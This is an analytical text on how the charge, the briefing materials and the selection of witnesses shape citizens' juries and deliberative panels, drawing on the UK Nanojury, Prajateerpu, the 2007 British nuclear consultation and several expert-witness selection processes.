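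The UK Nanojury lasted 12 weeks. In the first six, the jurors discussed young people and exclusion, a topic they had chosen, and the organisers helped them find witnesses, including youth workers, drug rehabilitation workers and senior police officers. In the next six, they discussed nanotechnology, which the funders and organisers had set as the topic, and the organisers alone chose the witnesses. Singh, who worked on the project, thinks the second arrangement left the jurors in a largely passive role (*The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*).

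Singh reports that most of the scientists and policy makers paid attention only to the discussions of nanotechnology. The Department of Trade and Industry promised in September 2005 to respond to the jury's recommendations but had not done so when Singh wrote. Singh argues that consulting people early about a technology does little good if nobody asks whether the research meets their needs. Jurors in Calderdale were worried about crime, education and drug use, but they could not answer the funders' question by saying that science should deal with those problems first.

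This contrast does not measure the effect of the charge on a verdict. Given a free choice, most people would probably pick a topic closer to their own lives than nanotechnology, and a government that has to make decisions about nanotechnology cannot base them on a report about excluded teenagers. The same jurors also spent six weeks on their own topic before turning to nanotechnology, so it is impossible to tell whether they judged it differently from a jury that started with it.

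### Three filmed futures in Andhra Pradesh

A citizens' jury in southern India was followed by a fierce dispute over the options its members were given. In 1999 the government of Andhra Pradesh published Vision 2020, a plan to transform the state's economy, developed with the consultants McKinsey. The World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) were its main outside funders. Small farmers had almost no part in shaping the plan, although about three-quarters of the state's people worked in agriculture.

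Five organisations set out to give them a say: a coalition of local groups promoting agricultural diversity, the University of Hyderabad, India's national biodiversity planning project, and two British institutes, the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) and the Institute of Development Studies (IDS). They called the exercise Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict", and held it in a village from 25 June to 1 July 2001. Pimbert and Wakeford, two of the organisers, describe it in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (2003).

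The jury had 19 members, 18 of them small farmers and one an office worker from a town. Fourteen were women, and nearly all came from the lowest castes or from indigenous groups. University researchers found them by asking community groups for names and then interviewing the people they suggested. The researchers looked for farmers near or below the poverty line who had no close ties to campaign groups or parties and were likely to speak up. Pimbert and Wakeford write in *An introduction to Prajateerpu* that they deliberately favoured poor and marginalised people, so the jury was not meant to be a cross-section of the population.

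The jurors first watched three films of 30 minutes each, made to look like television news reports from the future.

| Film | Future of farming in the state | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Vision 2020 | Larger farms, more machinery and GM crops; share of people on the land falls from 70% to 40% by 2020 | The state government, with a World Bank loan |
| Organic exports | Environmentally friendly farming for national and foreign markets, driven partly by supermarkets in rich countries | An international organic farming federation and a United Nations trade body |
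| Local food | Self-reliant villages that buy few fertilisers or pesticides and trade over long distances only in surpluses and goods they cannot produce | Gandhi's writings, indigenous peoples' organisations and some farmers' unions |

Thirteen witnesses then argued for one future or another. They included a state agriculture official, a representative of the seed and pesticide company Syngenta, the Asian head of the organic federation and a British small farmers' leader. The jurors had about as much time to question the witnesses as the witnesses had to speak, and they used it to dispute the framing of the issues. The Syngenta witness linked GM crops to the food needs of a growing population. One juror asked why, if food was short, he had a surplus at home that he could not sell. Another, told that GM crops would let farmers do without pesticides, asked why pesticide companies would allow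 that.

The jurors could pick one of the three films, combine parts of them, or write something new. In their list, they opposed the planned cut in the number of people living off the land, the merging of farms, contract farming, machinery that replaces workers, GM crops, and losing control over medicinal plants. They wanted self-reliant farming, community control over resources, healthy soils, and many kinds of crops and livestock.

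In March 2002 the two British institutes launched the report at the Houses of Parliament in London, with one of the jurors present. Wakeford and Pimbert (2004) recount in the second part of *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* that DFID's office in India complained of "gross misinformation" about its work. IDS, which received 60% to 70% of its budget from DFID at the time, removed the report from its bookshop and later put it back with a disclaimer. The two institutes then opened an online forum on the methods, and some of the comments appear in Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues (2003), *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches*.

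Several contributors criticised the jury. Francisco Sagasti, a Peruvian development researcher, pointed out that the names for it came from community groups linked to campaigning organisations, which probably already opposed modern farming. He also thought two of the selection rules conflicted, because articulate farmers would usually have had dealings with such organisations. Keith Bezanson and Nigel Cross, who directed IDS and IIED, shared the worry about bias, extended it to the three futures, and saw "a very strong appearance" of bias. They would have accepted a jury of people opposed to modernisation if the report had declared the bias and interpreted the verdict in its light, but they thought it had not.

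The organisers concede that the films were simplified. The organic federation's witness told the jury that the second film gave supermarkets control of organic exports, although farmers could keep control of the market if they exported only their surplus. Two members of the oversight panel had checked the scripts for fairness. A panel member later called the films "a bit of a caricature at times" and thought this helped the jurors see the bigger picture. L. David Brown of Harvard University acknowledged in the forum that the films may have been unbalanced. But he was not surprised that small farmers disliked a future that threatened their hold on the land, and he warned that hiding this consequence for the sake of balance would also distort the verdict.

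Priya Deshingkar and Craig Johnson, who had spent a year doing fieldwork in the state, questioned the options themselves. They found that many poor people wanted to leave farming but lacked the skills and money to do so. If that is right, these people most needed to consider better-paid work outside agriculture, which was not the main subject of any of the three farming futures.

Complaints about the witnesses are harder to assess, because the two sides disagree about the facts. According to Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford in *The people's vision*, researchers who had not attended wrote in 2007 that several witnesses called the process rigged, and implied that one from the seed company Monsanto had complained. Kuruganti and colleagues reply that the company was Syngenta, that no complaint from its witness is on record, and that the only witness to object was a very rich farmer who thought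 the jury had too many poor people. However, the World Bank, DFID and the United Nations trade body stayed away despite repeated invitations. Pimbert and Wakeford accept that these absences may have weakened the case for some of the futures.

The organisers' main defence, made by Kuruganti and colleagues, is that the charge of manipulation would be more convincing if the jurors had chosen one of the three films instead of building their own vision. This is only partly persuasive, because most of what the jurors wanted matches the third film and most of what they opposed matches the first. The line about medicinal plants has no obvious counterpart in the organisers' summaries of the films, so it may well be the jurors' own. But farmers with a few acres each might have rejected Vision 2020 whatever films they had seen, or without seeing any. With one jury, the effect of the films cannot be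 separated from the effect of choosing these 19 people.

A second defence is that the critics applied the wrong standard. In *Reflections on the e-forum on participatory processes for policy change* (2003), Pimbert and Wakeford argue that critics who accuse them of lacking objectivity misunderstand their work, which was action research, in which researchers work with a group to change its situation. Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy at the University of Sussex, agreed that this was an "entirely legitimate" tradition. He distinguished between using a panel to close an argument down, by prescribing what should be done, and using it to open one up, by showing how the issue looks from a neglected position. On this view, a partisan jury can be useful as long as nobody presents its verdict as the considered judgment of the whole population, though the name "people's verdict" suggests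 that it is. John Gaventa of IDS, who also defended the selection of jurors, asked whether anyone would have raised these concerns about rigour if the jury had favoured the government's plan. That is a fair question about the critics' motives, but a biased selection would have been just as much of a problem if the verdict had gone the other way.

### The same technology in different settings

In these cases, organisers kept some subjects off the agenda and participants noticed, which suggests that the verdicts might have differed under another charge. None of the cases included a second panel to test this. Few researchers have run such a test with groups, although many have tried different wordings on people reading alone.

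In *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance* (2017), an early attempt to vary how people deliberated, Bellamy, Lezaun and Palmer held workshops on geoengineering experiments with majoritarian, consensual and individualistic deliberations. Their main finding was that an experiment's acceptability depended on whether people thought it could be controlled. Governments can learn from this what to address, but three workshops were too few to establish that the form of deliberation had changed anyone's judgment.

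The same researchers then varied the policy around a technology. *Perceptions of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage in different policy scenarios* (Bellamy, Lezaun and Palmer, 2019) reports a one-day experiment with 33 Oxfordshire residents in March 2018. The technology burns plant matter for energy, captures the carbon dioxide and buries it. Because plants take in carbon dioxide as they grow, this can lower the amount in the atmosphere. Nearly four in five participants knew little or nothing about it. All participants heard the same introduction, answered a survey and discussed the technology for 75 minutes in three groups. At that point 73% supported it, and the groups did not differ significantly.

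After lunch, each group received a different scenario for how governments might introduce the technology. The groups discussed their scenarios for two hours, and everyone took the survey again.

| Group | What governments would do | Members who supported this approach | Support for the technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion (11 people) | Tax fossil fuel power plants; require them to convert, with fines | 9 | No significant change |
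| Subsidy (12) | Pay for each amount of carbon dioxide removed; guarantee a higher price for the energy | 4 | Significant fall |
| Persuasion (10) | Lobby energy companies; certify those that take part | 8 | No significant change |

Nine of the second group's 12 members liked paying companies for the carbon dioxide they removed, but 11 opposed the price guarantee. They compared it with the guaranteed price for electricity from Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Britain, and expected consumers to pay for it. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that the guarantee probably turned the group against the technology, and that public support for a technology depends on the policy that comes with it.

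The group's opinion of underground storage also fell, even though how a company earns its money doesn't affect whether buried gas leaks. Dislike of the subsidy may have spread to the whole technology. This is roughly what Barisione's second step would predict, since members who come to see companies as profiting at the public's expense will blame them and trust their plans less. The group may instead have happened to spend more time on storage. One member did insist that companies should get the payments only if they stored the gas properly.

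The experiment is small, and the statistical tests treat the 33 people as independent, although they had talked in their groups for more than three hours. Each scenario also had only one group, with its own facilitator, so support in the second group could have fallen because of the facilitator or the mix of people. Judging by the reasons members gave, the price guarantee is still the most likely cause.

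If the result holds, it shows how hard it is to write a neutral charge. The organisers described the price guarantee in a single plain sentence that did not mention nuclear power, but the members brought up Hinkley Point themselves. A panel in a country without such a dispute might have passed over the same sentence. Bellamy and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the finding applies to other countries.

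## Written briefing materials and who edits them

A single accurate sentence about a price guarantee probably turned one group in the Oxfordshire experiment against a technology. A panel's briefing materials contain hundreds of sentences, and someone decides which to include, how to word them and what to put next to them. Checking each sentence for errors will not show whether the document as a whole favors one side.

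### How an accurate document can lean

Suppose a town asks a panel whether to build an incinerator that would burn household waste and heat 5,000 homes. The council can write a leaflet that favours the plan without making a false statement. It can mention the homes and leave out the contract that commits the town to supplying waste for 25 years, or put the homes on the first page and the contract on page 17. It can state as fact that the town will run out of landfill by 2030, when this is a forecast by its own engineers that a local recycling group disputes. It can compare the incinerator's yearly soot with that of a few wood stoves and not mention the other pollutants. It can colour the incinerator the same green as recycling on every chart. It can give the cost as £95 million when the engineers' estimates ran from £80 million to £140 million.

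A supporter and an opponent of a technology could use the same facts to write leaflets that lean in opposite directions. Whoever writes a leaflet has to choose its length, order and colours. The important questions are whether those choices mostly favour one side and whether the person making them has a stake in the panel's verdict.

### Experiments on people reading alone

Researchers have tested some of these choices by randomly giving people different versions of a short text. In *Like Artificial Trees?*, Corner and Pidgeon (2015) gave about 400 people in Britain descriptions of geoengineering. Some read a version that compared the technologies with natural processes, likening machines that take carbon dioxide from the air to trees, and others read a version without such comparisons. Those who read the natural version were more likely to support geoengineering, although the proposals were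 the same.

Even a balanced text can change opinions. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, randomly divided more than 1,800 Americans into two groups. One group received almost no information about nanotechnology, and the other read a short account of its possible benefits and risks. The account divided people by their values without changing the average opinion. People who valued individual freedom and established authority became more positive, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility became more negative. Without the text, the two kinds of people hardly differed. The same balanced document could therefore leave one panel in agreement and split another, depending on the members' values.

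These effects may fade during a two-day event if they depend on first impressions. Survey respondents read a short text about a technology that many have barely heard of, then answer straight away without hearing anyone dispute the text. Panel members have more time, hear from people who challenge it, and bring up their own associations, as the Oxfordshire group did with Hinkley Point. In the Irish pilot, people who received the experts' papers at home barely changed their views.

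A panel could also make the effect larger. All the members get the same document, so if the writer left out an option, there may be nobody in the room who knows enough to raise it. Only experiments in which groups discuss a slanted text can show which of these happens.

### The court ruling that forced a new consultation

Organisers seldom publish drafts of their briefing materials. After a complaint about a 2007 British consultation on nuclear power, however, an outside body traced how one set of handouts was produced and who made the final changes.

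In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It held a consultation in early 2006 and announced that July that nuclear power had a role in the country's future electricity supply. Greenpeace challenged this decision in court, and on 15 February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan ruled it unlawful. The Market Research Standards Board, which later judged the handouts, mistakenly dates the ruling to September 2006. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) and The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* both give the February date.

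In a passage reprinted in *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, the judge wrote that a court should find a flawed consultation unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". He decided that it had in this case. According to Monckton Chambers, which had a barrister on Greenpeace's side, he found that the 2006 paper read like a list of issues, made no proposals, and gave people too little information for an intelligent response. It was also misleading about the position of the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, an independent body that advised the government on nuclear waste. The committee published its draft report two weeks after the consultation closed, so nobody could respond to it. The judge declared the decision unlawful but did not quash it, although Greenpeace had asked him to.

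The government launched a new consultation in May 2007, this time stating a preliminary view that the public would benefit if energy companies could choose to invest in new nuclear stations. This was reasonable, since the judge had criticised the earlier paper for making no proposals, but it meant that the sponsor of the public events had declared a preference about their outcome.

Some remarks by ministers suggest that the government's preference was already fixed. Paul Dorfman of the University of Warwick, one of the consultation's main critics, collects them in *Nuclear consultation*. After the ruling, Tony Blair, then prime minister, said that it would change the consultation but not the policy. His successor, Gordon Brown, told MPs in July 2007, while the new consultation was still running, that "we have made the decision to continue with nuclear power".

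### Nine events on one Saturday

The ministry, which changed its name that summer from the Department of Trade and Industry to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform, hired the research company Opinion Leader to run the public events. The company's former joint chairman, Deborah Mattinson, was Brown's personal pollster. The Independent's *PM 'used crony to fix nuclear power inquiry'* reports that she had left the joint chairmanship to work for Labour but remained a senior figure in the parent company, and that Opinion Leader insisted she had no part in the project.

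On 8 September 2007 the company held events called "Talking Energy" in Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, Exeter, Leicester, Liverpool, London, Newcastle and Norwich. It had recruited 949 people to match the make-up of the British population. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the organisers modelled the events on earlier "citizens' summits" about health and pensions. The day resembled a deliberative poll shortened to a few hours. Participants watched films and slides, read handouts, talked at tables, and used handheld pads to vote on some questions at the start and again later.

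Ministry officials were available to answer technical questions. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and the Green Alliance had pulled out of the consultation just before the events, complaining that it gave unfair information and did not properly consider alternatives to nuclear power. Participants therefore seem to have learned the case against nuclear power mainly from handouts and films that its opponents had not written. *The Ecologist's 'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power (2007)* quotes Neil Crumpton of Friends of the Earth as saying, "We were never able to put our side of the case across." This was partly because the groups had chosen to withdraw.

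### Who had the last word on the handouts

Opinion Leader had overall responsibility for the slides, handouts and reference sheets. It also worked on the films with the ministry, a production agency and the Central Office of Information, the government body that managed the contract. The Market Research Standards Board describes several rounds of checking.

| Who saw the drafts | What they did |
|---|---|
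| Officials from the ministry and the Central Office of Information | Reviewed drafts at various stages |
| A citizens' advisory board, at three meetings | Judged whether the material was easy to understand and use, and commented on bias |
| 30 members of the public, at a test run | Tried out the written drafts and some film scripts, mainly for ease of understanding |
| Environmental groups, the nuclear industry, unions, energy companies, public bodies and an academic | Received early drafts three days before a workshop, discussed whether they were fair, and had four days to send written comments |
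| Those who had attended the workshop | Had five days to comment on revised drafts, which were not the final ones |
| The ministry | Read the last comments, decided how to respond and proposed changes, which Opinion Leader approved |

Up to the workshop, the process looks like a serious attempt at balance. Another agency chose the stakeholders, who represented opposed interests. Workshop participants also told Opinion Leader not to present assertions as facts without a source, and the company sent the stakeholders a note explaining what it was doing about their comments.

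In the last round, the ministry, which wanted a particular answer, took over handling the stakeholders' comments and decided which to act on. Opinion Leader approved the changes in team meetings or over the phone without having seen all the comments, so it could not tell whether the ministry had passed over an objection.

The Board accepted that the ministry was best placed to judge technical comments, but objected that some comments might not have been technical and that Opinion Leader had no way of finding out. A complaint that a page gave too much space to one side, for instance, can be judged without technical expertise. The Board also thought that where the handouts cited an easily available source, the company should have looked it up or asked someone independent of the ministry to do so. The company could not rely on the stakeholders to catch everything, since they had checked mostly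 what they knew about and never saw the final drafts.

The company also kept no record of who changed what, when, why and at whose request. Small edits can each be defensible and still add up to a bias that nobody intended. An editor might shorten one objection to save space, drop an estimate because two sources disagree, and replace a critic's phrase with a simpler one. The Board wrote that without a record, Opinion Leader could not assess the cumulative effect of such changes. A careful final review of the materials might still have revealed it, but nobody at the company did one.

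Outsiders have also struggled to get information about the case. The energy ministry, which had taken over the subject by then, withheld some of its information about the complaint, and the information regulator, the ICO, told it to reconsider (*Department of Energy and Climate Change*, 2010).

### What the participants read

Greenpeace (2007) sent the Board a 33-page complaint that quotes the handouts at length. Some of its objections concern questions on which experts disagreed, such as whether nuclear power is cheaper than wind. Others show how accurate sentences can mislead.

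The handout on radioactive waste told participants that the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management had recommended burying the country's existing waste deep underground, and that the government believed "new waste could be managed in the same way". The handout correctly limited the committee's advice to existing waste and attributed the belief about new waste to the government, but a reader could easily think that the committee supported the plan for new waste too. The committee had stated in March 2007 that its recommendations did not apply to waste from new power stations, and its chair had written that they were neither a red nor a green light for new reactors. According to Greenpeace, the handouts left this out.

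The government had a substantive argument, because the chair had also written in 2006 that the options on the committee's shortlist could accommodate waste from new stations. But the judge had found the first consultation misleading about the committee's position.

Estimates of how much carbon dioxide nuclear power saves can vary greatly with the assumptions behind them. One handout put the saving from existing nuclear stations at 5% to 13% of Britain's emissions, assuming gas and coal stations would otherwise have produced the electricity. The Sustainable Development Commission, the government's advisory body, had estimated that replacing those stations with new ones would cut emissions by about 4% from their 1990 level, assuming the alternative was mainly gas. Dorfman writes that participants received the 4% figure late in the day, halfway down page 17 of a handout. By then they had spent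 hours hearing about climate change as the reason to consider nuclear power.

Several handouts relied on comparisons. Participants read that a major nuclear accident in Britain was less likely than a meteorite more than a kilometre wide hitting the earth, and that companies would build up money for decommissioning "just like a pension plan". The pension comparison makes a fund that has to grow for 40 to 60 years sound routine, although pension funds sometimes end up with too little money.

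Another handout said the average radiation dose from the nuclear industry was "one thousandth (0.015%)" of the dose from natural sources and X-rays. One thousandth is 0.1%, nearly seven times as much, so at least one figure was wrong. Greenpeace objected that the average hides higher doses near nuclear sites but did not mention the inconsistency. The error is not evidence of bias, but if the complaint quotes the handout correctly, nobody corrected it in any round of checking.

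The complaint also covers design. Nuclear power and renewables appeared in green, and coal, oil and gas in blue, which Greenpeace thought invited people to see nuclear power and renewables as alike. The colours could also be a fair way to separate low-carbon sources from the rest. A participant in Newcastle recalled that the film played "doom ridden music" behind the alternative viewpoints and calm music behind the government's. This account rests on one person's memory, because Greenpeace asked for the film but did not receive it.

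Opinion Leader asked participants whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about benefits, for example that nuclear power stations "could make an important contribution" to reducing emissions, but asked how concerned or satisfied they were about waste and safety. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which could have raised the figures for the benefits.

The main question began "In the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security". Richard Wilson of Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, pointed out that it could just as easily have started from the "highly uncertain economic costs and personal health impacts" of nuclear power. Barisione would call this alternative a counterframe. The wording may have been deliberate. openDemocracy's *Problems with the nuclear consultation* argues that the government had built its approach on research which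 found some support for new nuclear power when people saw it as a partial response to climate change. Premack and Bennett, who evaluated a later British dialogue about small reactors, advised organisers in *3KQ evaluation report for ANT dialogue* to treat framing as a central part of the design.

Greenpeace was a party to the dispute, and parts of its complaint are weak. It claims that the handouts cited the Sustainable Development Commission only where it supported nuclear power. But it also quotes a London participant who recalled a line in the materials about the commission's view that Britain could have a sustainable energy policy without nuclear power. She objected that participants got only brief references to opposing views but a detailed case from the government. The complaint also criticises the reference sheets for understating wind and solar power, although a Cardiff participant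 it quotes said that she never received them and found them "by far the most balanced information". The Board lists the sheets among the materials used on the day, but if she was right, they cannot have swayed anybody in Cardiff. Greenpeace quotes only a handful of the 949 participants, and everyone it quotes is critical, so the quotations show that some people noticed a slant but not how many.

### The Board's finding and the replies

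The Market Research Standards Board enforces the code of conduct of the Market Research Society, to which Opinion Leader belonged at the time. Rule B14 requires researchers to take reasonable steps to ensure that people are not led towards a particular answer. The Board decided that, when the organisers of an event also supply the information, this rule requires the materials to be accurate, balanced and comprehensive.

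In October 2008 it found that the company had broken the rule. It had seen "a number of examples" of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information, and concluded that they created a "material risk" of participants being led towards a particular answer. It said the breach was not minor or trivial and required the company to correct its process. It did not list the examples, so the ruling does not show which of Greenpeace's objections were right.

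Viki Cooke, chief executive of Opinion Leader, rejected the ruling. *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (Daily Research News, 2008) quotes her as saying that the society was not competent to assess these new methods and that the project was "sound and fair". She also accused Greenpeace of coming to it with its mind made up. She told Bain (2008), in *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods*, that the company had not renewed its membership because the code did not suit the range of its work.

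Cooke had a point about the rules, since the Board itself acknowledged that it had no guidelines on preparing materials for deliberative events. But the Board's main criticisms did not depend on special knowledge of deliberation, because a company can keep a list of changes to any document, or read the final version before printing it.

In Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, the energy ministry defended the consultation, replying that the events were "only one component of a wider massive consultation", that the Board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints, and that the lack of guidelines was the industry's problem. The four rejections have no bearing on the merits of the complaint that the Board upheld.

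The argument about scale is stronger. The ministry also received about 2,700 written responses and held meetings with interest groups and with people who lived near nuclear sites. In its white paper, *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008), the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform insisted that the consultation was not a referendum and that it had given more weight to arguments than to numbers. However, only the events were meant to capture the views of a representative sample of the public. Everyone else who took part had chosen to respond or had a particular interest. Giving more weight to arguments also does not remove the problem, because the handouts could influence which arguments people made. Participants who never learned that the waste committee had set limits on its advice were unlikely to raise those limits.

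### Opinions before and after

Opinion Leader's official report on the events came out in December 2007. The results for the questions with two votes appeared within a week in *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007), by World Nuclear News, an industry news service.

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about safety and security | 61% | 53% |
| Very or quite concerned about safety and security | 87% | 83% |
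| Not concerned about safety and security | 11% | 17% |
| Very concerned about new nuclear waste | 69% | 60% |
| Not concerned about new nuclear waste | 8% | 10% |

By the end of the day, 60% agreed that nuclear power could make an important contribution to cutting emissions, and 63% agreed that it could make an important contribution to securing energy supplies. On the main question, 44% thought that giving companies the option to build nuclear power stations was in the public interest, 37% disagreed, and 18% neither agreed nor disagreed. Dorfman gives 45% in favour, and the headline in The Ecologist gives 46%, based on early results.

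Most of the shift was from "very" to "quite" concerned. On waste, about 90% of participants were concerned both before and after. If the handouts reassured people, they did so only slightly.

Even this small change may have had little to do with the handouts. According to Greenpeace, the organisers asked people at each table to raise their concerns about waste and security, then to consider what would reassure them, and then had everyone vote on those two subjects again. Discussing reassurance could have lowered the figures whatever the participants had read. The organisers also showed the results of votes, so people could see how others had answered.

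Greenpeace reports that the organisers displayed the most important question, on support for new power stations, at the start of the day but did not take a vote on it until the end. Nobody therefore knows whether support rose or fell during the events.

The Board ruled on the steps the company had taken, and "material risk" means only that the materials could have led people. Finding out whether they did would have required giving corrected handouts to a comparable group, which nobody did. The margin on the main question was narrow enough for an effect to matter. Among 949 participants, a lead of 44% to 37% is about 66 people, so the two sides would have been level if 33 of them had changed from support to opposition.

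Better handouts would not necessarily have reduced the vote for nuclear power, though. Some participants noticed the slant and resented it. One, who had arrived in Newcastle neither for nor against new power stations, left "bewildered and somewhat disgusted". *What the public say* (Burall and Shahrokh, 2010) quotes an independent evaluation which found that participants generally thought the exercise worth the money if the government listened. Some people may have voted no because they suspected that the government had already decided, and handouts that gave opponents a fair hearing might have won some of them over.

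## How expert witnesses are chosen

People who attended the 2007 nuclear events could put technical questions to ministry officials but not to Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, which had withdrawn. A panel can question only the people present, so it matters a lot how they came to be there. Organisers usually decide which subjects need covering, list names, send invitations, replace the many invitees who decline or withdraw, and brief the final group. The list can become unbalanced at any of these steps without anyone intending it.

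### From a list of subjects to five speakers

*Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017) cites a classification by Lansdell (2011) that sorts witnesses into four kinds: specialists with technical or legal knowledge, representatives of interested groups, people with direct experience of the issue, and members of the public who have no special knowledge but reflect some part of the population. Organisers mostly invite the first two kinds. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) examined the Scottish wind farm juries in detail and compared them with nine other projects on energy and the environment. The board that oversaw the Scottish juries looked for witnesses in industry, universities and campaign groups, and decided against inviting people to describe living near a wind farm, so jurors would hear about that only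 from each other or second-hand.

The next step is to find names. Board members in Scotland suggested people through their networks, which is quick but leaves out anyone they had never come across. *Selecting the experts* (ModShane, 2012) describes a more open process, used for a 2012 online discussion of GM food. The organisers invited anyone to make nominations, approached groups on both sides and received 66 nominations. An advisory panel whose members held opposing views agreed on the mix of expertise before it saw the names. The organisers asked the panel for more suggestions where there were gaps, and it unanimously chose five people, though the choice also depended on who was available.

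On most lists, many of the candidates are unavailable. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and the organisers of a panel on electricity in New Brunswick, Canada, approached 34 to get seven. About two-thirds of the Scottish candidates declined because of other commitments, and half of those mentioned family or caring responsibilities. The Scottish juries met on Saturdays in three towns, the organisers paid only expenses, and the verdicts would not inform any decision.

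The people who drop out are unlikely to be a random sample. The Scottish organisers invited several women, none of whom could come, so all seven witnesses were men. Women were under-represented in every case Roberts and Lightbody reviewed. Unpaid weekend work also appeals most to people who care strongly about the subject, which Roberts and colleagues suggest is one reason neutral witnesses are hard to find.

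Inviting equal numbers of supporters and opponents can still produce an unbalanced list of witnesses if one side accepts more often. For example, if an organiser invites 50 supporters of a technology and 50 opponents, and 40% of the supporters accept but only 20% of the opponents do, the list will have 20 supporters and 10 opponents. A panel that picked six names from it at random would hear, on average, from four supporters and two opponents.

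Organisers who are short of witnesses turn to people they can reach. In Scotland, the organisers could find nobody else, so one of the seven witnesses was a board member who had helped decide what the jurors should hear.

Organisers then assign each witness a role in the briefing. The Scottish organisers asked the one neutral witness to explain the context "rather as a teacher might" and the four advocates to present evidence, stories and arguments for their own positions. Unlike the advocates, the neutral witness spoke without an opponent. Jurors found this talk helpful, but some of them, and other witnesses, doubted that it was neutral. One witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". The organisers asked all the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did.

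### Who makes the choice

Roberts and colleagues set out five ways of selecting witnesses, from the least to the most preferable.

1. The body that commissions the panel recommends them.
2. The oversight panel recommends them.
3. The participants decide how to identify and select them.
4. The participants choose from a "menu" of people who have agreed to be candidates.
5. The participants themselves identify the people to approach.

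The ranking is based on the idea that participants should control what they hear. If experts or officials choose the witnesses, people who already shape the policy agenda also shape the panel's agenda, and outsiders may suspect manipulation even when there is none.

The main objection to letting panel members choose the expert witnesses is that they may not know whom to ask. Someone new to the subject of burying nuclear waste might think of an engineer and a doctor but not of a hydrogeologist, who studies how water moves through rock. Marris and Joly report that environmental groups raised a similar concern about the 1998 French conference on GM crops. The groups told the organisers that members would invite only large organisations such as Greenpeace, because the small groups most active on the issue were little known. Members may also pick experts who share their existing views.

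Some organisers avoid this problem by choosing the first speakers themselves and letting the panel choose later ones, once its members know enough to see what is missing. Panels on infrastructure in Victoria and energy in New South Wales worked this way. South Australia went further in 2016, when it held two juries on the nuclear industry. The first jury, with 50 members, chose speakers from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to a public inquiry. For the second, with 350 members, a group of stakeholders suggested 160 names and the jurors added 40.

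Roberts and Lightbody found that organisers recruited witnesses more easily where jurors had said whom they wanted to hear. Experts may find it harder to turn down a jury than an organiser. But the South Australian candidates had already written to an inquiry, and their evidence could affect a real decision, so they might have accepted an invitation from anyone.

Organisers also keep a good deal of power when a panel picks its experts from a list they have drawn up. In 1999 a Swiss panel of 28 people considered GM food at an event modelled on the Danish consensus conference. The organisers asked about 230 people to be experts, 79 were willing, and the panel chose 18 of them, according to Skorupinski, Baranzke and colleagues (2007) in *Consensus Conferences – A Case Study*.

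The panel chose its expert witnesses with the help of short profiles written by a committee from industry, science, government, the media and campaign groups. Skorupinski and her colleagues interviewed people involved, who recalled that committee members were tempted to influence the panel through these profiles and the fact sheets. Members from industry also used shared meals to try to persuade participants who disagreed with them. The interviewees thought this had backfired, though they were speaking five years later. The final vote was 15 to 13, so it would have been a tie if one person in the majority had switched sides.

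### Four meanings of balance

Nearly every organiser promises a balanced list of witnesses, but "balanced" can mean at least four things. Suppose a panel has to decide whether to let fish farms raise salmon gene-edited to grow faster. The organisers have 12 willing candidates and room for five, the most common number in Roberts and Lightbody's cases. Three geneticists, a food safety scientist, an economist and a fish farmer are in favour. An ecologist, two river fishermen, a villager who lives beside a fish farm and a campaigner are against. A lawyer is undecided.

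| Meaning of balance | Witnesses | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for and against | Geneticist, economist, ecologist, campaigner, lawyer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Range of disciplines | Geneticist, food safety scientist, ecologist, economist, lawyer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of scientific opinion | Three geneticists, food safety scientist, ecologist | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Experience of affected people | Fish farmer, two fishermen, villager, and a geneticist to explain the method | 2 | 3 | 0 |

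An organiser could defend any of these lists in good faith. The third assumes that the five natural scientists reflect opinion in their fields.

A rule of equal numbers is the easiest to check, but many different witness lists satisfy it. Choosing two of the six supporters and two of the five opponents, with the lawyer in the middle, gives 150 possible lists (15 pairs of supporters times 10 pairs of opponents), and 90 of them leave out the ecologist. A panel given one of those 90 would hear no natural scientist speak against the fish and might conclude that none opposes it. Equal numbers also suggest that an issue has only two sides. All the wind farm witnesses whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the for-and-against format, and most thought it too simple.

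Witnesses from many disciplines raise more kinds of considerations, but having only one witness per field hides disagreement within it. The Swiss panel heard seven scientists, four people from campaign groups, three from industry, a politician, an official, a doctor and a lawyer. Everyone interviewed called the list balanced, but only one of the seven scientists was an ethicist. Skorupinski and colleagues argue for at least two, because ethicists disagree with one another and a panel that hears only one cannot learn what the others would dispute.

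The weight of scientific opinion is a sensible guide to factual questions, such as whether the edited salmon are safe to eat. It is less helpful in deciding whether to allow them, because that also depends on who gains and who bears the risk. The five speakers at a British citizens' summit on climate change in 2007 came from government, business, a trade union, a consumer body and a university, and none presented an opposing argument. That is easy to justify if the question is whether the climate is changing, but harder if the question is what the government should do about it. The government's speaker also had 20 minutes, while the others had five each.

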